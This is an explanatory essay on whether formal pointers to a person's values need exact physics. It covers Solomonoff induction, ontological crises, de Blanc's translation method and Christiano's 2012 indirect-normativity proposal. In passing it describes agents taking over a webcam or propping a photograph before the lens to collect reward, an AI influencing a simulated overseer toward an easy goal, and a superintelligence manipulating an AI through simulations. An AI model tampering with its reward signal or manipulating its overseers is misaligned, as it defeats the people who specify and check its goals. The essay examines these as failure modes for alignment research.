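# Do formal pointers to a person's values need exact physics or a correct fundamental world model?

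## What a formal pointer is and where physics enters it

A formal value pointer is a mathematical goal for an artificial intelligence (AI), defined in terms of what a particular person would judge to be good. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field that works on getting AI systems to pursue what people want. Instead of listing good outcomes, the designer writes a formula that depends on the person. For example, the formula might define an outcome's value as how good Alice would find it after thinking about it for a very long time. Several researchers have tried to write such formulas in full, and all of them faced the same difficulty. Alice is a physical being, so a formula can refer to her only through some description of the world she lives in, and nobody has a complete and correct description of that world.

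*Indirect decision theory*, an essay on the alignment reference site Arbital, begins with a utility function, which assigns every possible world a number for how good it is. Some such function can probably describe a person's preferences, but it likely has no simple specification, and the person certainly does not know it. The essay therefore defines a world's utility as how good the person would judge it to be after an idealized process of reflection. The AI then takes the action with the highest expected utility. With this approach, the designer does not need to know what is good, only how to refer to someone who could work it out.

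Nick Bostrom named this approach indirect normativity. The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines it as an attempt to specify an AI's values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) turned it into a precise goal, though he did not think he had solved the problem of controlling an AI.

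### From the formula to Alice

People can refer to Alice by name because they share a world and can ask which Alice the speaker means. A formula contains numbers, functions and programs, so "Alice" in it is an undefined symbol. The designer could use a language model to interpret the name, since the model has learned from text how people use names. The reference would then depend on whatever inside the model corresponds to Alice, which is also a description of the world, though nobody wrote it by hand.

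Suppose a toy world consists of a row of a thousand cells, each black or white, and a fixed rule that turns each row into the next. Writing each row under the one before it gives a tall table of the world's history. At row 2,000 of this table, a person named Alice is the pattern in cells 500 to 540. Questions reach her as patterns in the cells to her left, and she answers by turning cell 541 black for yes or white for no.

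A designer who wants an AI to do what Alice would approve of starts with a world description, here the rule plus the first row, which together make a short program that prints the table. The designer then adds a locator, which specifies row 2,000, cells 500 to 540, and the code for questions and answers. The table holds only Alice's answers to questions she was asked. To find out what she would say about an outcome she never considered, the formula has to copy her pattern out of the table, put a new question to its left, apply the rule for as many rows as she needs to think, and read cell 541. This procedure defines the person model, a function from questions to answers. Finally, the judgment assigns an outcome x utility 1 if the person model answers yes to "is x good?", and 0 otherwise.

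If the designer gets the rule slightly wrong, the table comes out different after a few rows, and at row 2,000 cells 500 to 540 hold a bit of wall. The rule still runs on the bit of wall and cell 541 still ends up black or white, so the utility function is as well defined as before, but it has nothing to do with Alice. An AI that maximizes it competently will get no signal that anything went wrong. The wrong cell numbers might instead pick out her neighbour Bob, and too few rows of thinking would give Alice's hasty opinions rather than her considered ones.

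### Weighing every possible world at once

Nobody can write the program that outputs our world. One way around this is to let the formula range over all programs and give each a weight, which usually depends on the program's length.

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, introduce the idea with two thousand-digit numbers. One is random, and the other is a thousand 9s. The phrase "one thousand 9s in a row" describes the second completely in about twenty-five characters, while the shortest complete description of the first is more or less the number itself. The Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov replaced English phrases with computer programs. Fix a universal Turing machine U, an idealized computer that can run any program. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x:

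K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

A hypothesis here is a program that gives a probability to each possible next observation, given the observations so far. It also has a complexity, K(ν), which is the length of the shortest program for the hypothesis ν. The universal prior gives each hypothesis the starting weight 2^−K(ν). Every computable hypothesis gets some weight, and each extra bit of length halves it, so a hypothesis that needs ten more bits than its rival starts with about a thousandth of the rival's weight. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed predicting with the weighted average of all the hypotheses' predictions and updating the weights by Bayes' rule as observations come in.

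The choice of U changes a string's complexity by at most a constant. A program written for one machine will run on another if an interpreter goes in front of it, so the two complexities differ by at most the interpreter's length. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of Lisp and Python, where one fixed number bounds the difference for every string. But *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) notes that an additive constant in K becomes a multiplicative constant in the prior. An interpreter of 1,000 bits, which is very short, could shift a weight by a factor of up to 2^1000.

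Rathmanner and Hutter concede that for any string, however complex, some machine gives it a complexity of 1. They regard such machines as pathological and assume a "natural" one, for which a short interpreter exists on an agreed reference machine. But they admit that nobody has agreed on the reference machine and that "natural" has no rigorous definition. In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) treats the dependence on the machine as more serious. If two machines are fixed in advance, their values for complexity per symbol converge as the data grow, but for one particular sequence the gap between two machines can be arbitrarily large. The second case applies to a value pointer, since it concerns one person and a finite amount of data about her.

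### Solomonoff's bound

The universal prior is attractive because of a theorem that Solomonoff published in 1978. Let μ be the true process behind the observations, and let ξ be the weighted average of all hypotheses. At each step, ξ and μ each give a probability to the next bit, and the theorem bounds the squared difference between these probabilities, summed over all steps. *Error Bounds for Universal Solomonoff Sequence Prediction* (Hutter, 2000) states that, for binary data, the expected value of this infinite sum is below ½ · ln 2 · K(μ), up to an additive constant.

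Suppose the true process takes 1,000 bits to write down. Ignoring the constant, the total expected squared error is then at most about 347. A predictor whose probabilities were off by 0.1 at every step would reach that bound after about 35,000 observations, so errors of that size cannot continue forever. The bound holds because the average includes the true hypothesis with weight 2^−K(μ). As a result, ξ assigns any data at least 2^−K(μ) times the probability that μ assigns it, which limits how much worse ξ can predict than μ, on average, over all steps combined. The bound depends on the machine U, and a bad enough choice of U makes it arbitrarily large, as *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) points out.

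The theorem covers only predictions of observations. Rathmanner and Hutter count it as an advantage that good prediction does not require finding the true hypothesis. Good predictions are enough for weather forecasting, but using a pointer requires locating a person inside the hypothesis. Suppose two programs give the same probability to every observation anyone will ever make, but compute it differently, so that only one contains a recognizable Alice in its workings. Bayes' rule multiplies both weights by the same number at every step, so no amount of data changes their ratio. That ratio is set by the prior, which depends on the choice of U.

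The theorem also assumes that μ is one of the hypotheses. Statisticians call a hypothesis class realizable when it contains the true process and misspecified when it does not. For the universal prior, realizable means that some program could generate the world's observations with the right probabilities. Rathmanner and Hutter think this assumption is safe because every physical system we know of is computable, provided that the machine has a source of random bits to cover quantum mechanics. Sterkenburg calls it an inductive assumption like any other, and one that is hard to evaluate, since there is no evident reason why nature should be limited to what our computers can compute.

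A misspecified hypothesis class can keep a learner from ever settling on an answer. Suppose the class contains only "heads 70% of the time" and "heads 30% of the time", and the coin is fair. Each head shifts the odds towards the first hypothesis and each tail shifts them back by the same factor, so the odds wander without limit, and the learner is nearly certain of 70% at some times and of 30% at others. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) list this oscillation among the things that can go wrong, along with bad estimates of latent variables, the quantities that a model infers but nobody observes directly. They also point out that even if the world is not computable, the universal mixture's total prediction loss exceeds that of any computable predictor by no more than a constant. Vanessa Kosoy,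 a researcher in alignment theory, said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), that in the Bayesian setting you have guarantees only for environments that match something in your prior. The two claims are compatible because keeping up with the best available predictor is a weaker achievement than converging on the truth. A pointer that looks for Alice among the latent variables of a hypothesis seems to need something closer to the truth.

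Finally, no computer can run Solomonoff's predictor. Sterkenburg gives the short proof, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by always adding a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of one half or less. The sequence is computable, and the predictor never learns it. Real systems can therefore only approximate the ideal, and *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) works out how much error this can add. If the approximation's total prediction loss exceeds the ideal's by η bits, averaged over worlds drawn from the prior, then the extra prediction error is also of order η on average, but in a single world μ it can reach the order of η · 2^K(μ). With η at a thousandth of a bit and K(μ) at only 100 bits, that term is about 10^27. The paper's bad case is an artificial predictor that is near-perfect everywhere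 except after one rare opening sequence, where it starts to guess at random. But Alice lives in a single world, and nobody can say how close a given approximation would come to the bad case there.

### Four things "needs exact physics" can mean

The question of whether a pointer to Alice needs exact physics consists of four questions, and answering one does not answer the others.

1. Authorship: must the designer write the true laws into the goal?
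2. Coverage: must the hypothesis class contain the true laws?
3. Knowledge: must the AI know the true laws?
4. Fidelity: must the person model be exact?

Nobody can meet the authorship demand today, because no accepted theory joins general relativity, which physicists use for gravity, with quantum theory, which they use for everything else. A finished theory would not be enough either, because laws alone do not determine the state of the world. The designer in the toy example likewise needed the first row as well as the rule. A designer could write the best current theory into the pointer, but would then risk an ontological crisis, in which the AI replaces that theory and the terms of its goal no longer match anything in the new one.

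Coverage requires much less of the designer. A formula can range over every program without its author knowing which one describes our world, and Christiano's proposal and a later one called QACI both take advantage of this. Coverage does require the world to be computable, or close enough to something computable for the purpose at hand. How close it must be depends on what the formula does with the hypotheses.

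A goal can be definite even if the AI pursuing it doesn't know what it specifies. A will that leaves a nephew "whatever is in the safe" has a definite content before anyone opens the safe. Similarly, an AI could act on its best guess about what the formula evaluates to and improve the guess as it learns. Knowing the laws of physics would not remove the need to guess. Demski and Garrabrant observe that an agent might know the true physics and the initial conditions and still be able to work out the consequences only very roughly. Such an agent might therefore have only a rough estimate of what Alice would conclude after a thousand years of thought.

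The fidelity demand can fail when the other three hold. With the right rule and the wrong cell numbers, the toy designer gets a flawless simulation of Bob. The fidelity demand might also be unnecessary, since a model that leaves out most of Alice's cells could conceivably answer every important question as she would. Solomonoff's bound doesn't help decide this, because it measures errors in the probabilities of observations, and no one has shown how an error of a given size in those probabilities would change someone's judgment. The long deliberation makes the question harder, because the person model has to run for many steps before it answers, and a small inaccuracy at each step may fade or may grow until the answer is no longer the one the person would give.

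## Goals that name a physical thing: the diamond example and ontological crises

The damage from a wrong physics is easiest to see in a goal that names a physical thing. Diamond is the standard example because it seems to need no theory of human values. A chemist can define the amount of diamond in one line, as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* uses this definition in a thought experiment about a "diamond maximizer", an agent with unlimited computing power whose only goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The agent's designer has to find what corresponds to diamond in whatever model of the world the agent uses.

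### What the formula counts as the physics changes

Hutter's idealized agent AIXI uses the universal prior to weigh all the programs that could be turning its actions into its observations and rewards, and acts to maximize expected reward. The designer knows what each program's output means, because it has to match the bits from the agent's webcam, but nothing else in the program has a known meaning. The best program may contain an atom-by-atom model of the Earth, but there is no general rule for reading the number of diamonds out of it. Rewarding the agent for pictures of diamonds doesn't help, because it could take control of the webcam. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, makes the same point with an agent that earns reward when its camera shows smiling faces and ends up keeping a photograph in front of the lens.

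Suppose instead that the designer lives around 1900, knows about atoms but not nuclei, and restricts the agent's hypotheses to universes of classical atoms. Each atom has an integer for its element, with 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The goal is then easy to write as the number of type-6 atoms whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 atoms. Arbital calls this agent AIXI-atomic. The thought experiment also gives the agent a simple rule for turning simulated light into webcam data, so that locating the agent in its world adds no difficulty.

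As long as the evidence fits classical atoms, the formula counts diamonds. Then the agent sees the results of quantum experiments. All its hypotheses describe universes made of classical atoms, so the simplest one that fits is a universe containing an enormous computer that simulates nuclear and quantum physics and controls the webcam. The formula is unchanged and still well defined, but it now counts type-6 atoms in the outer universe around the computer, not the diamonds on Earth, which are data inside it. It is not obvious how such an agent would behave.

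AIXI-atomic's hypothesis class is misspecified, but the agent can still predict its webcam input well, because classical atoms can form a computer and a computer can imitate any computable physics. Its designer would see an agent that understands quantum experiments. Building in a better theory of physics would not make her safe either. According to Arbital's page, the same design with quantum fields in place of atoms might avoid this failure, but physicists have known about quantum fields for less than a century, and something else may underlie them. Soares notes that the Standard Model, the current theory of particles, seems computable to any finite precision, and that reality looked Newtonian to scientists of earlier centuries.

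An agent that can replace its model has a different problem. The nuclear model contains protons, neutrons and electrons but no objects of type 6, so the formula refers to nothing until someone translates it. "A nucleus with six protons" is the obvious translation of "carbon atom", but Arbital's page calls the general task "utility rebinding" and reports that nobody has even a candidate formula for it. The obvious translation also settles questions that the old model could not express. It would count a diamond made of carbon-14, which has six protons and forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon, but has two more neutrons and is radioactive. Half of the carbon-14 in such a diamond would turn into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. Whether the diamond should count is a decision about what to value, which the original goal does not determine.

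In quantum field theory, protons aren't basic objects either. A covalent bond is a concentration of electron density between two nuclei, with no sharp line between bonded and not bonded, and the same lump of matter may be in a superposition of diamond and graphite. "Exactly four bonds" therefore has a definite meaning only after the designer has chosen a threshold for a bond and a rule for superpositions. All sensible choices give the same answer for the stone in a ring, but they could disagree about the unfamiliar arrangements of matter that a powerful maximizer would search through.

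The goal would probably need translating into a new model long before any new physics. A realistic agent doesn't model the world atom by atom. It thinks about wings when it designs an aircraft and about atoms when it does chemistry, and it is likely to find a more efficient way of representing diamonds before it discovers anything new about what they consist of. Demski and Garrabrant list both ontological crises and building models with several levels of detail as open problems in *Embedded Agency*.

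### De Blanc's method

Peter de Blanc introduced the term "ontological crisis" in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). He proposed a procedure that automatically translates a goal from an old model O₀ to a new model O₁.

Both models have a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent takes an action x, the model moves to a new state, and the new state produces an observation. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probabilities of the next state, with a column for each current state. Another matrix, A, gives the probability of each observation in each state. The goal is a utility function U over the states of O₀.

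De Blanc looks for a stochastic map φ, which takes each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one. A new state then gets the average of the old utilities, weighted by φ:

U₁(s) = Σₜ φ(t | s) · U(t)

To choose φ, he tries to make it as close as possible to an isomorphism, a relabelling of states that leaves every probability as it was. This takes a second map ψ from the old model to the new one. (De Blanc writes φ⁻¹, although it need not be a true inverse.) Start in some state of the new model, translate it into the old model with φ, let the old model predict the effect of an action, and translate the prediction back with ψ. The result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also predict similar observations. De Blanc measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence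 D(P ‖ Q), which is zero when Q equals P and grows as Q becomes a worse prediction of P. He then minimizes the sum

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

where D adds up the divergences of all the columns. (His printed formula has an extra factor in the two observation terms that makes the matrix sizes incompatible, so the version above follows his description in words.)

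His example is an agent in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. A simple hill-climbing search, run ten times from random starting values, gave this as its best φ:

| | New square 1 | New square 2 | New square 3 | New square 4 | New square 5 |
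|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old square 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old square 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old square 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old square 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The old utilities were 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the new ones are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. The agent should stand at the right end of the longer corridor, which is what most people would say.

The map gets this right although it predicts the corridor badly in places. For example, if the agent steps right from the middle square, it lands on square 4. In the old model, the middle square translates to about half old square 2 and half old square 3, and a step right turns this into half old square 3 and half old square 4. The ψ the search found sends old square 3 to new square 4 with probability 0.715 and to the middle square with probability 0.283, and it sends old square 4 to the right end. The old model therefore gives the true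 outcome a probability of only 0.36 and the right end almost 0.5. De Blanc's goal still carries over because it concerns an end of the corridor, which the agent can see.

De Blanc's method translates other goals less well. Suppose the agent wanted to stand on square 3 of the old four-square corridor, which is two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. In the five-square corridor, two steps from the left end is the middle square and one step from the right end is square 4. De Blanc's map gives square 4 utility 1 and the middle square utility 0.496. Nothing in the original goal supports preferring one reading to the other, or valuing the middle square at about half. The utilities come from choosing the map that makes the two models' predictions agree best.

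Symmetry can make the answer arbitrary. De Blanc requires φ to depend only on the structure of the models, not on the labels of the states. In a corridor whose two ends look alike, an agent might have a single action that moves it one step in a random direction. A map that leaves the corridor as it is and a map that flips it end to end then fit equally well, but the second turns a goal about one end into a goal about the other. This happens even if the new model is an exact copy of the old one.

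The sum also gives every state equal weight, so in a large model φ would mostly fit whatever takes up most of the states, whether or not that is relevant to the goal. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It is computationally intractable for large models, the search found several local optima even on his tiny example, and he leaves open what to do when the agent's sensors change. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, argues that no single procedure should be expected to work everywhere, because the problem is a family of problems. For example, replacing a model with a more detailed one is different from moving a goal into a new social setting.

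### What should inherit the value

De Blanc's method looks for the new states that behave like the old ones. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discusses why value should carry over at all. He imagines people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could conclude that heat doesn't exist and the universe has lost something precious, or that heat is still in the warm water and is made of parts. Yudkowsky recommends the second conclusion as a default, so that people who learn that X consists of Y feel about Y as they felt about X.

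He presents this as advice, not as a fact about heat. Someone who stops valuing warmth and someone who values moving particles are both consistent, and neither wants to become the other. So he appeals to the intuitions of a person who hasn't yet settled on either view. This works for people, who keep their feelings about warmth whatever theory they adopt. AIXI-atomic has no such feelings, and its goal is already consistent, so any rule for rescuing the goal has to come from the designer.

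The default is also unclear when a concept splits or turns out to be empty. If people had valued the "heat" of chili peppers together with the heat of a fire, their concept would correspond to two unrelated things in physics. If they had come to believe that the valuable thing was caloric, the fluid that heat was once thought to be, they could look for whatever most resembles caloric, perhaps electricity. Yudkowsky thinks it makes more sense to start again from the feeling of warmth that came before the false theory. But a formula defined in terms of caloric contains no record of that feeling, so an agent that has only the formula cannot do this.

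Stuart Armstrong works on the same problem under the name concept extrapolation. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview, he describes a spectrum that runs from whether a repainted car is still a car to a change of fundamental physics. His formalism describes a model by its features, such as the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, and a probability distribution over their values. The ideal gas law describes how these features vary together. To move to a model of bouncing atoms, one must translate between the two sets of features, and can then check whether the atoms reproduce the old law. An exact match means the new model only adds detail, while an approximate match means the old model contained errors and a goal stated in its terms may need repair. Armstrong says the formalism is so general that it is easy to construct examples where extrapolation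 works or fails, and that how well it works for human values is more a question for experiments than for theory.

He uses inertial mass and energy as examples of concepts that made sense only in Newton's universe. He thinks each has only one real successor in relativity, though he allows that physicists may have discarded others. Temperature, in contrast, has two successors: the physicist's derivative of energy with respect to entropy, and the feeling of a hot day.

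Mass may be a harder case than he suggests. Newtonian mass is the same for every observer, and the masses of the parts add up to the mass of the whole. In relativity no quantity has both properties. Suppose two lumps, each with a rest mass of 1 kg, collide head-on, each moving at 60% of the speed of light, and stick together. Rest mass is the same for every observer, but it doesn't add up, because the combined lump has a rest mass of 2.5 kg. Relativistic mass does add up, at 1.25 kg for each moving lump, but it depends on how fast the observer is moving. In 1973 the philosopher Hartry Field argued that Newton's word "mass" therefore referred partly to rest mass and partly to relativistic mass. An agent whose goal is to increase a probe's mass could succeed by accelerating it if "mass" means relativistic mass, but not if it means rest mass.

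A pointer that defers to a person can leave these decisions to her, so Alice could decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. But the formula first has to identify Alice. If it describes her as a structure of carbon atoms, it can fail when the agent's model of physics changes, just as a description of a diamond can. The Arbital page on diamonds raises this problem for an agent that should ask its programmers when in doubt but can find only quantum fields.

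A commenter under that page thought the worry came from the toy example. In the commenter's view, serious proposals define behaviour directly in terms of the agent's perceptions, rather than picking out a programmer by hand in a fixed ontology. Whatever process first taught the agent what a programmer is should work again under a new theory. This is a good reply to anyone who would write "carbon" or "Alice" into a list of particle types, but it assumes that the process picked out the right thing the first time and will pick out the same thing when the model changes.

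### Pointing at a sample

People used the word "diamond" for centuries before anyone knew that diamonds consist of carbon, so you don't need to know a thing's nature to refer to it. Saul Kripke, in lectures in 1970, and Hilary Putnam, in a 1975 essay, explained how this is possible. On their account, someone attaches a word like "gold" or "water" to samples, and others learn the word from that person. The word then refers to whatever has the same underlying nature as the samples, rather than to whatever fits the speaker's description.

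In his best-known argument, Putnam imagines Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that its lakes and rivers contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical formula, XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two apart. Putnam argues that "water" nevertheless meant H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth, because each community's samples came from its own lakes, so ignorance of chemistry did not make the reference vague.

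A designer could use the same idea by putting a diamond in a box and defining the goal as "more of the same kind of stuff as the thing in this box". She doesn't need to write any physics into the goal. If scientists later discover nuclei, or something underneath quantum fields, the sample is still in the box and its nature hasn't changed. The agent does need a model that contains the box, a way to locate it, and a meaning for "same kind".

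The words "same kind" bring the difficulty back. The stone in the box is a diamond, but it is also a lump of carbon, a crystal, something transparent, a natural mixture of carbon isotopes and a thing that someone once dug up. A causal link to the stone doesn't settle which of these kinds the speaker meant. Philosophers call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as", because the question is whether the speaker named the stone as a diamond or as a crystal. Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny discuss it as a gap in the causal theory, and a common response is that the speaker must have some description in mind after all. Putnam also accepted that which similarities matter depends on people's interests, and gave the example of "jade", which covers two different minerals.

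The same ambiguity arises along the causal chain. Arbital's page suggests identifying diamonds as the causes of pictures of diamonds, but a picture's causes include the stone, the light that hit the camera and the pixels on a screen. Armstrong considers an AI trained on videos of happy people. The hypothesis that the reward is for the videos fits the data perfectly, and he believes "actual humans being happy" would rank not far behind, well ahead of stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. If he is right, which he says he has not proved, ruling out the videos would leave roughly the right target. Arbital's page also notes Christiano's warning that a distant superintelligence could run many simulations of the AI and so make itself the most probable cause of the AI's observations.

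More labelled samples narrow down which category is meant. A piece of graphite labelled "not this" rules out carbon in general, and a synthetic diamond labelled "this" rules out "dug up" as a requirement. But a sample can only distinguish two categories if it belongs to one and not the other. Nobody in 1900 could have labelled a piece of carbon-14, so labels from 1900 leave open whether carbon-14 counts. Research on "natural latents" looks for conditions under which different good models must share some of their categories. If they do have to share some, there might be few candidate categories.

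If the designer points at Alice instead, "the same kind of thing" could mean the same species, and "the same person" could mean her body, her mind, or whoever holds her job. Pointing at a sample means the designer doesn't need to know whether Alice is made of particles or fields. But the sample doesn't specify which changes she can go through in a thousand years of reflection and still be the person whose judgment the formula counts.

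### Why a file might be easier to find than a diamond

Tamsin Leake claims that diamonds are a harder target than a person's recorded data. Her proposal, QACI, uses a long string of bits on a real computer as its landmark. The main reason to believe this claim is that the designer knows every bit of the file, so a search through a hypothetical world can test a candidate by comparing bits, without needing to know what the memory cells are made of. A thousand random bits would match by chance at any given place with a probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹. Files also don't raise the question of which isotopes count, since any copy with the same bits is the same file.

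In AIXI-atomic's false universe, its formula misses the diamonds on Earth because they exist only as data inside the giant computer. A file on Earth is also data inside that computer, but a search could in principle find its bits by reading through the simulation.

To do that, it would need a decoder that knows how the giant computer stores its simulated world. Leake's claim first assumes that some decoding rule finds the file and that the search can distinguish this rule from bad ones. Ordinary memory also holds electric charges, not bits, so every search needs a rule for reading charges as bits, and if any rule is allowed, some rule will read the file out of a brick wall. The designer therefore has to prefer simple decoders, and physics doesn't determine how strongly to prefer them. The claim also assumes that the true world, or something close enough to it, is among the hypotheses, and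 that the search can tell the original file from copies made elsewhere. Finally, the claim compares finding a diamond with finding a file, but the goal concerns a person. After finding the file, the formula still has to get from its bits to Alice, and from Alice to what she would say.

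## Christiano's 2012 proposal: a person defined by brain data and a universal prior

In Christiano's formula of April 2012, the designer copies the data about the person directly into the formula, so there is no need to search for a file. To collect the data, someone puts Alice in a closed room and records her answers to questions and other inputs. The recording can also include measurements of her brain. The formula defines the person model as the simplest program that fits the recording. It then runs this program in an imaginary environment where Alice has a very long time to think and a very powerful computer. Whatever she decides at the end determines the AI's goal.

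### From the recording to a number

Write the inputs as x₁, x₂, …, x_N and Alice's answers as y₁, y₂, …, y_N. A candidate program p reads the inputs and gives each answer a probability before seeing it. Its weight combines the universal prior with how well it predicted:

weight(p) ∝ 2^−ℓ(p) · p(y₁ … y_N | x₁ … x_N)

Here ℓ(p) is the length of the program in bits. A program's loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the recorded answers. Giving a recorded yes/no answer a probability of one half adds one bit of loss, and giving it a probability of one adds none. A program's score is its length plus its loss, and each extra bit halves its weight. The person model is the program with the lowest score. The formula could instead average over all programs by weight, which makes a difference only when several are nearly tied.

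The environment is another program, which takes what Alice has typed so far and computes what appears on her screen next. The formula runs the person model and the environment in turn until Alice announces a result. In Christiano's version the result is a single number, and the AI acts to make it as high as possible. The calculation has a fixed result, but that result can still reflect how the AI behaves. Late in her deliberation, Alice could use her computer to simulate the outside world, including the AI, and report a high number if the AI behaves well there. The real AI doesn't know the number, so it can only pick the actions that would go with a high one.

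Some readers who discussed the proposal in 2012 worried that the AI might choose its behaviour to influence the simulated Alice and get her to settle on a goal that is easy to satisfy. Others replied that she should take no information from the AI until she understood how to do so safely.

The formula uses only a program's output. The diamond maximizer's designer had to find carbon atoms in whatever model the agent used, but this formula applies the same criteria to a program that models quantum fields and one that models neurons. The formula contains no physical terms that a new theory could make obsolete. The drawback is that the designer cannot choose which program gets the lowest score.

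Christiano called his proposal the first precise goal he knew of that was "not terrible", meaning that it would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without caveats or restrictions. He also told readers that they wouldn't want to run an AI with these values, but that a precise proposal at least allows precise objections. Later, in his answer to the forum question *What is paul-boxing?*, he wrote that newer ideas had mostly superseded the step of modelling a person in a box, and that the box had never been necessary. He thought the other half of the proposal, inferring what someone values from what they would actually do in a favourable environment, was probably more important.

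### Which program has the lowest score

Many programs fit any recording. Three of them show what can happen.

| Candidate | What adds to its length | Loss on the recording | Its response to a new question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of the recorded answers | Every answer | None | A default, such as "yes" every time |
| Direct model of Alice's brain | Every detail the model includes | A little on each answer, for every detail it leaves out | What a simplified Alice would say |
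| Full physics plus a locator | The laws, the starting state and the locator | Only what nobody could predict | What Alice would say, if the program has a way of putting the question to her |

The table has the lowest score when the recording is short. A thousand yes/no answers take about a thousand bits to list, and nobody can describe a person's mind in a thousand bits. Listing ten million answers takes ten million bits. If a brain model's loss averages half a bit per answer, its total loss is five million bits, so it scores lower than the table as long as describing the model takes fewer than five million bits.

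The comparison between brain model and physics works in a similar way. Suppose the brain model loses δ bits more than exact physics on each observation, on average, and the physics program is Δ bits longer. After N observations the brain model has lost N·δ extra bits, so physics has the lower score when

N · δ > Δ

With Δ = 10,000 bits and δ = 0.001, the brain model and the physics program have equal weight at N = 10 million. The odds shift abruptly around that point, from 2^1000 to 1 in favor of the brain model after nine million observations to 2^1000 to 1 in favor of the physics program after eleven million.

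A δ of 0.001 is a small error. If Alice would say yes half the time and the model gives yes a probability of 51.9%, its error is about 0.001 per answer. How long ten million observations take to collect depends on the kind of data. At forty words a minute, Alice would need more than a hundred eight-hour days to type ten million characters. A thousand electrodes in her brain, each read a thousand times a second, would produce ten million readings in ten seconds, though neighbouring readings would be so similar that each would add less information.

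If a good brain model's error were only a billionth of a bit per observation, physics would need ten trillion observations to catch up, or about 95,000 years of non-stop typing. Christiano seems to expect such errors to be small. In *What is paul-boxing?* he remarks that how a brain is physically represented makes little difference to predictions about the person.

The same arithmetic determines how much detail a brain model contains. A detail that takes 1,000 bits to describe is worth including if it saves more than 1,000 bits over the whole recording, or 0.0001 bits per observation when there are ten million of them. Details therefore enter the model according to how much they improve its predictions, rather than how much they affect Alice's judgment. Her heartbeat disturbs electrode readings all day, so a good model of the readings will include it. Her views on breaking promises might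 affect only fifty answers. If those are yes/no answers, getting them right saves at most fifty bits, so a detail about promises that takes more than fifty bits to describe isn't worth including.

An exact physical simulation would include her views on promises, because they follow from the rest of the simulation and add nothing to the program's length. For the same reason, it could be the shorter program as well as the more accurate one. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, an essay by Mark Xu, compares programs that predict what a person will type by simulating the person and the room, the whole Earth, or the whole universe from its beginning. The universal prior considers only a program's length, not how long it runs, and the early universe was probably much simpler to describe than a room with a person in it. Xu therefore thinks the shortest program may be one that simulates the whole universe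 and picks out the typing, even though that last step is likely to be very complicated.

A brain model can stay short by starting from a general rule for how human brains tend to be wired, instead of listing every connection in Alice's brain, and using the recording to narrow down which brain is hers. The information it learns about her then appears as loss on the early observations.

Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, had already noticed that if the universe has a short description, the best specification of a human consists mostly of a description of the universe and contains nothing specific to the human. This doesn't matter for predicting the recording, but a program that simulates all of history has no obvious place to insert a new question.

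### What it takes to find Alice

A program that simulates all of history still needs a locator. The observable universe has a volume of about 3.6 × 10⁸⁰ cubic metres. The Planck length, the smallest meaningful length in current physics, is 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, so the observable universe has room for about 8.5 × 10¹⁸⁴ cubes of that size. Specifying one of them takes 614 bits. The universe is 13.8 billion years old, or about 8 × 10⁶⁰ Planck times, and specifying one of these takes another 202 bits. The address of one Planck-sized cell at one moment in the universe's history is therefore about 817 bits long, or roughly a hundred bytes.

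An advantage of 0.001 bits per observation lets the physics program make up for a weight of 2^−817 in 817,000 observations. Most of the address gives unnecessary precision, since 326 bits are enough to specify the right cubic metre and the right second.

To read a recording, the program needs more than an address. It also needs a code that specifies which physical pattern counts as a 0, which counts as a 1, and in what order to read them. The recorder also moves, because the Earth travels around the Sun at about thirty kilometres per second. An hour into the recording, the equipment is about 100,000 kilometres from where it started. The locator therefore needs a rule for following an object, such as "stay with this lump of matter", written in terms of particles or fields. Nobody has worked out how long such a rule would be.

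Quantum mechanics adds to the number of bits needed to locate Alice. If the laws are deterministic and keep every outcome of every quantum event, history splits into branches. Alice exists in very few of them, and in most the same address contains empty space. Each of her parents passed on one of 2²³ possible sets of chromosomes, or far more counting recombination. If those draws trace back to quantum events, as seems likely, then picking out the branch where she was born, rather than a sibling, takes at least 46 bits. Every ancestor whose birth made a difference to her adds at least 46 more. A program that treats quantum events as chance doesn't have to specify a branch, but it gives the recorded answers a correspondingly low probability, so the same bits appear in its loss.

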